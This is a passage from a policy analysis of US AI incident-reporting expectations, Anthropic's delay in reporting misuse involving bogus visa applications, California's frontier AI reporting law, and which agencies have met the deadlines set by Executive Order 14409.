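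A legal basis was available in the Defense Production Act, which Biden's reporting rules had used (Boak, 2024, *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests to*). The task force's charter, adopted six days after the October statement, reportedly leaves open the question of a legal duty to report breaches. The October demand is therefore best described as a strong official expectation.

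Companies may comply anyway. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Commerce's action against Fable had also shown that officials could find a power to use when they wanted one. But a company that fears unpredictable punishment may report every trivial error, or let its lawyers argue that a serious one does not count.

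The statement defines neither "incident" nor "immediately". Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, so about two weeks may have passed. That could be a reasonable time to investigate or a serious delay, depending on when the company understood what it had found. Requiring a first notice within a set number of hours, with more time for a full report, would remove most of the doubt.

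California comes closer to imposing a real duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sets civil penalties. But the law targets deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover 20 bogus visa applications.

### Deadlines in Executive Order 14409

The June order gave agencies eight tasks with deadlines and one without. The tasks and dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service. "Unconfirmed" means that the completion date is not established, and the agency may well have finished on time.

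| Task and lead | Due | Done by then? | Source | Cannot be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise security of national security systems (Committee on National Security Systems) | 2 July | Unconfirmed | Congressional Research Service | Which defences changed on classified networks |
| Prioritise security of Pentagon systems (Defense Department) | 2 July | Unconfirmed | Congressional Research Service | The same, for military networks |
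| Issue directives to civilian agencies and extend help to states, towns and infrastructure (CISA) | 2 July | Unconfirmed; CISA normally publishes its directives | Congressional Research Service | How well each agency complies |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws (Treasury) | 2 July | White House announced the launch in mid-July | Insurance Journal | Whether it was working before the announcement |
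| Identify grants for research on finding flaws (Office of Management and Budget) | 2 July | Unconfirmed; grant notices are normally public | Congressional Research Service | Internal decisions about which grants qualify |
| Develop a classified benchmark (NSA) | 1 August | Unconfirmed | Congressional Research Service | The tasks, the threshold and the results |
| Design the voluntary framework (Treasury) | 1 August | Yes, according to an official | CBS News | The text, and which developers take part |
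| Widen hiring of cybersecurity specialists (Office of Personnel Management) | 1 August | Unconfirmed; job notices are normally public | Congressional Research Service | How many recruits work on AI in secret posts |
| Prioritise prosecutions for AI-assisted cybercrime (Justice Department) | None | Not applicable | Congressional Research Service | Sealed cases and investigations |

The record is least complete for work on secret systems, but secrecy does not explain every gap. CISA could list its directives and the personnel office could report how many people it recruited without helping an attacker. Even for the benchmark, the NSA could confirm the date it was ready.

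The Biden administration published more about its progress. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed on time every task due within 270 days of Executive Order 14110. The government was judging its own work, but the announcement gave outsiders claims to check. Trump still revoked the order less than six months later.

Meeting a deadline is also a poor measure of work that has to continue. The Treasury only has to launch a clearinghouse once, but it has to find and confirm software flaws every week. It had not specifically requested money for this work in its 2027 budget. Every June, Congress could ask the Treasury how many flaws the clearinghouse had confirmed, how many the software makers had repaired, and how long the repairs took. It could also ask about any drop in staff since the previous June.
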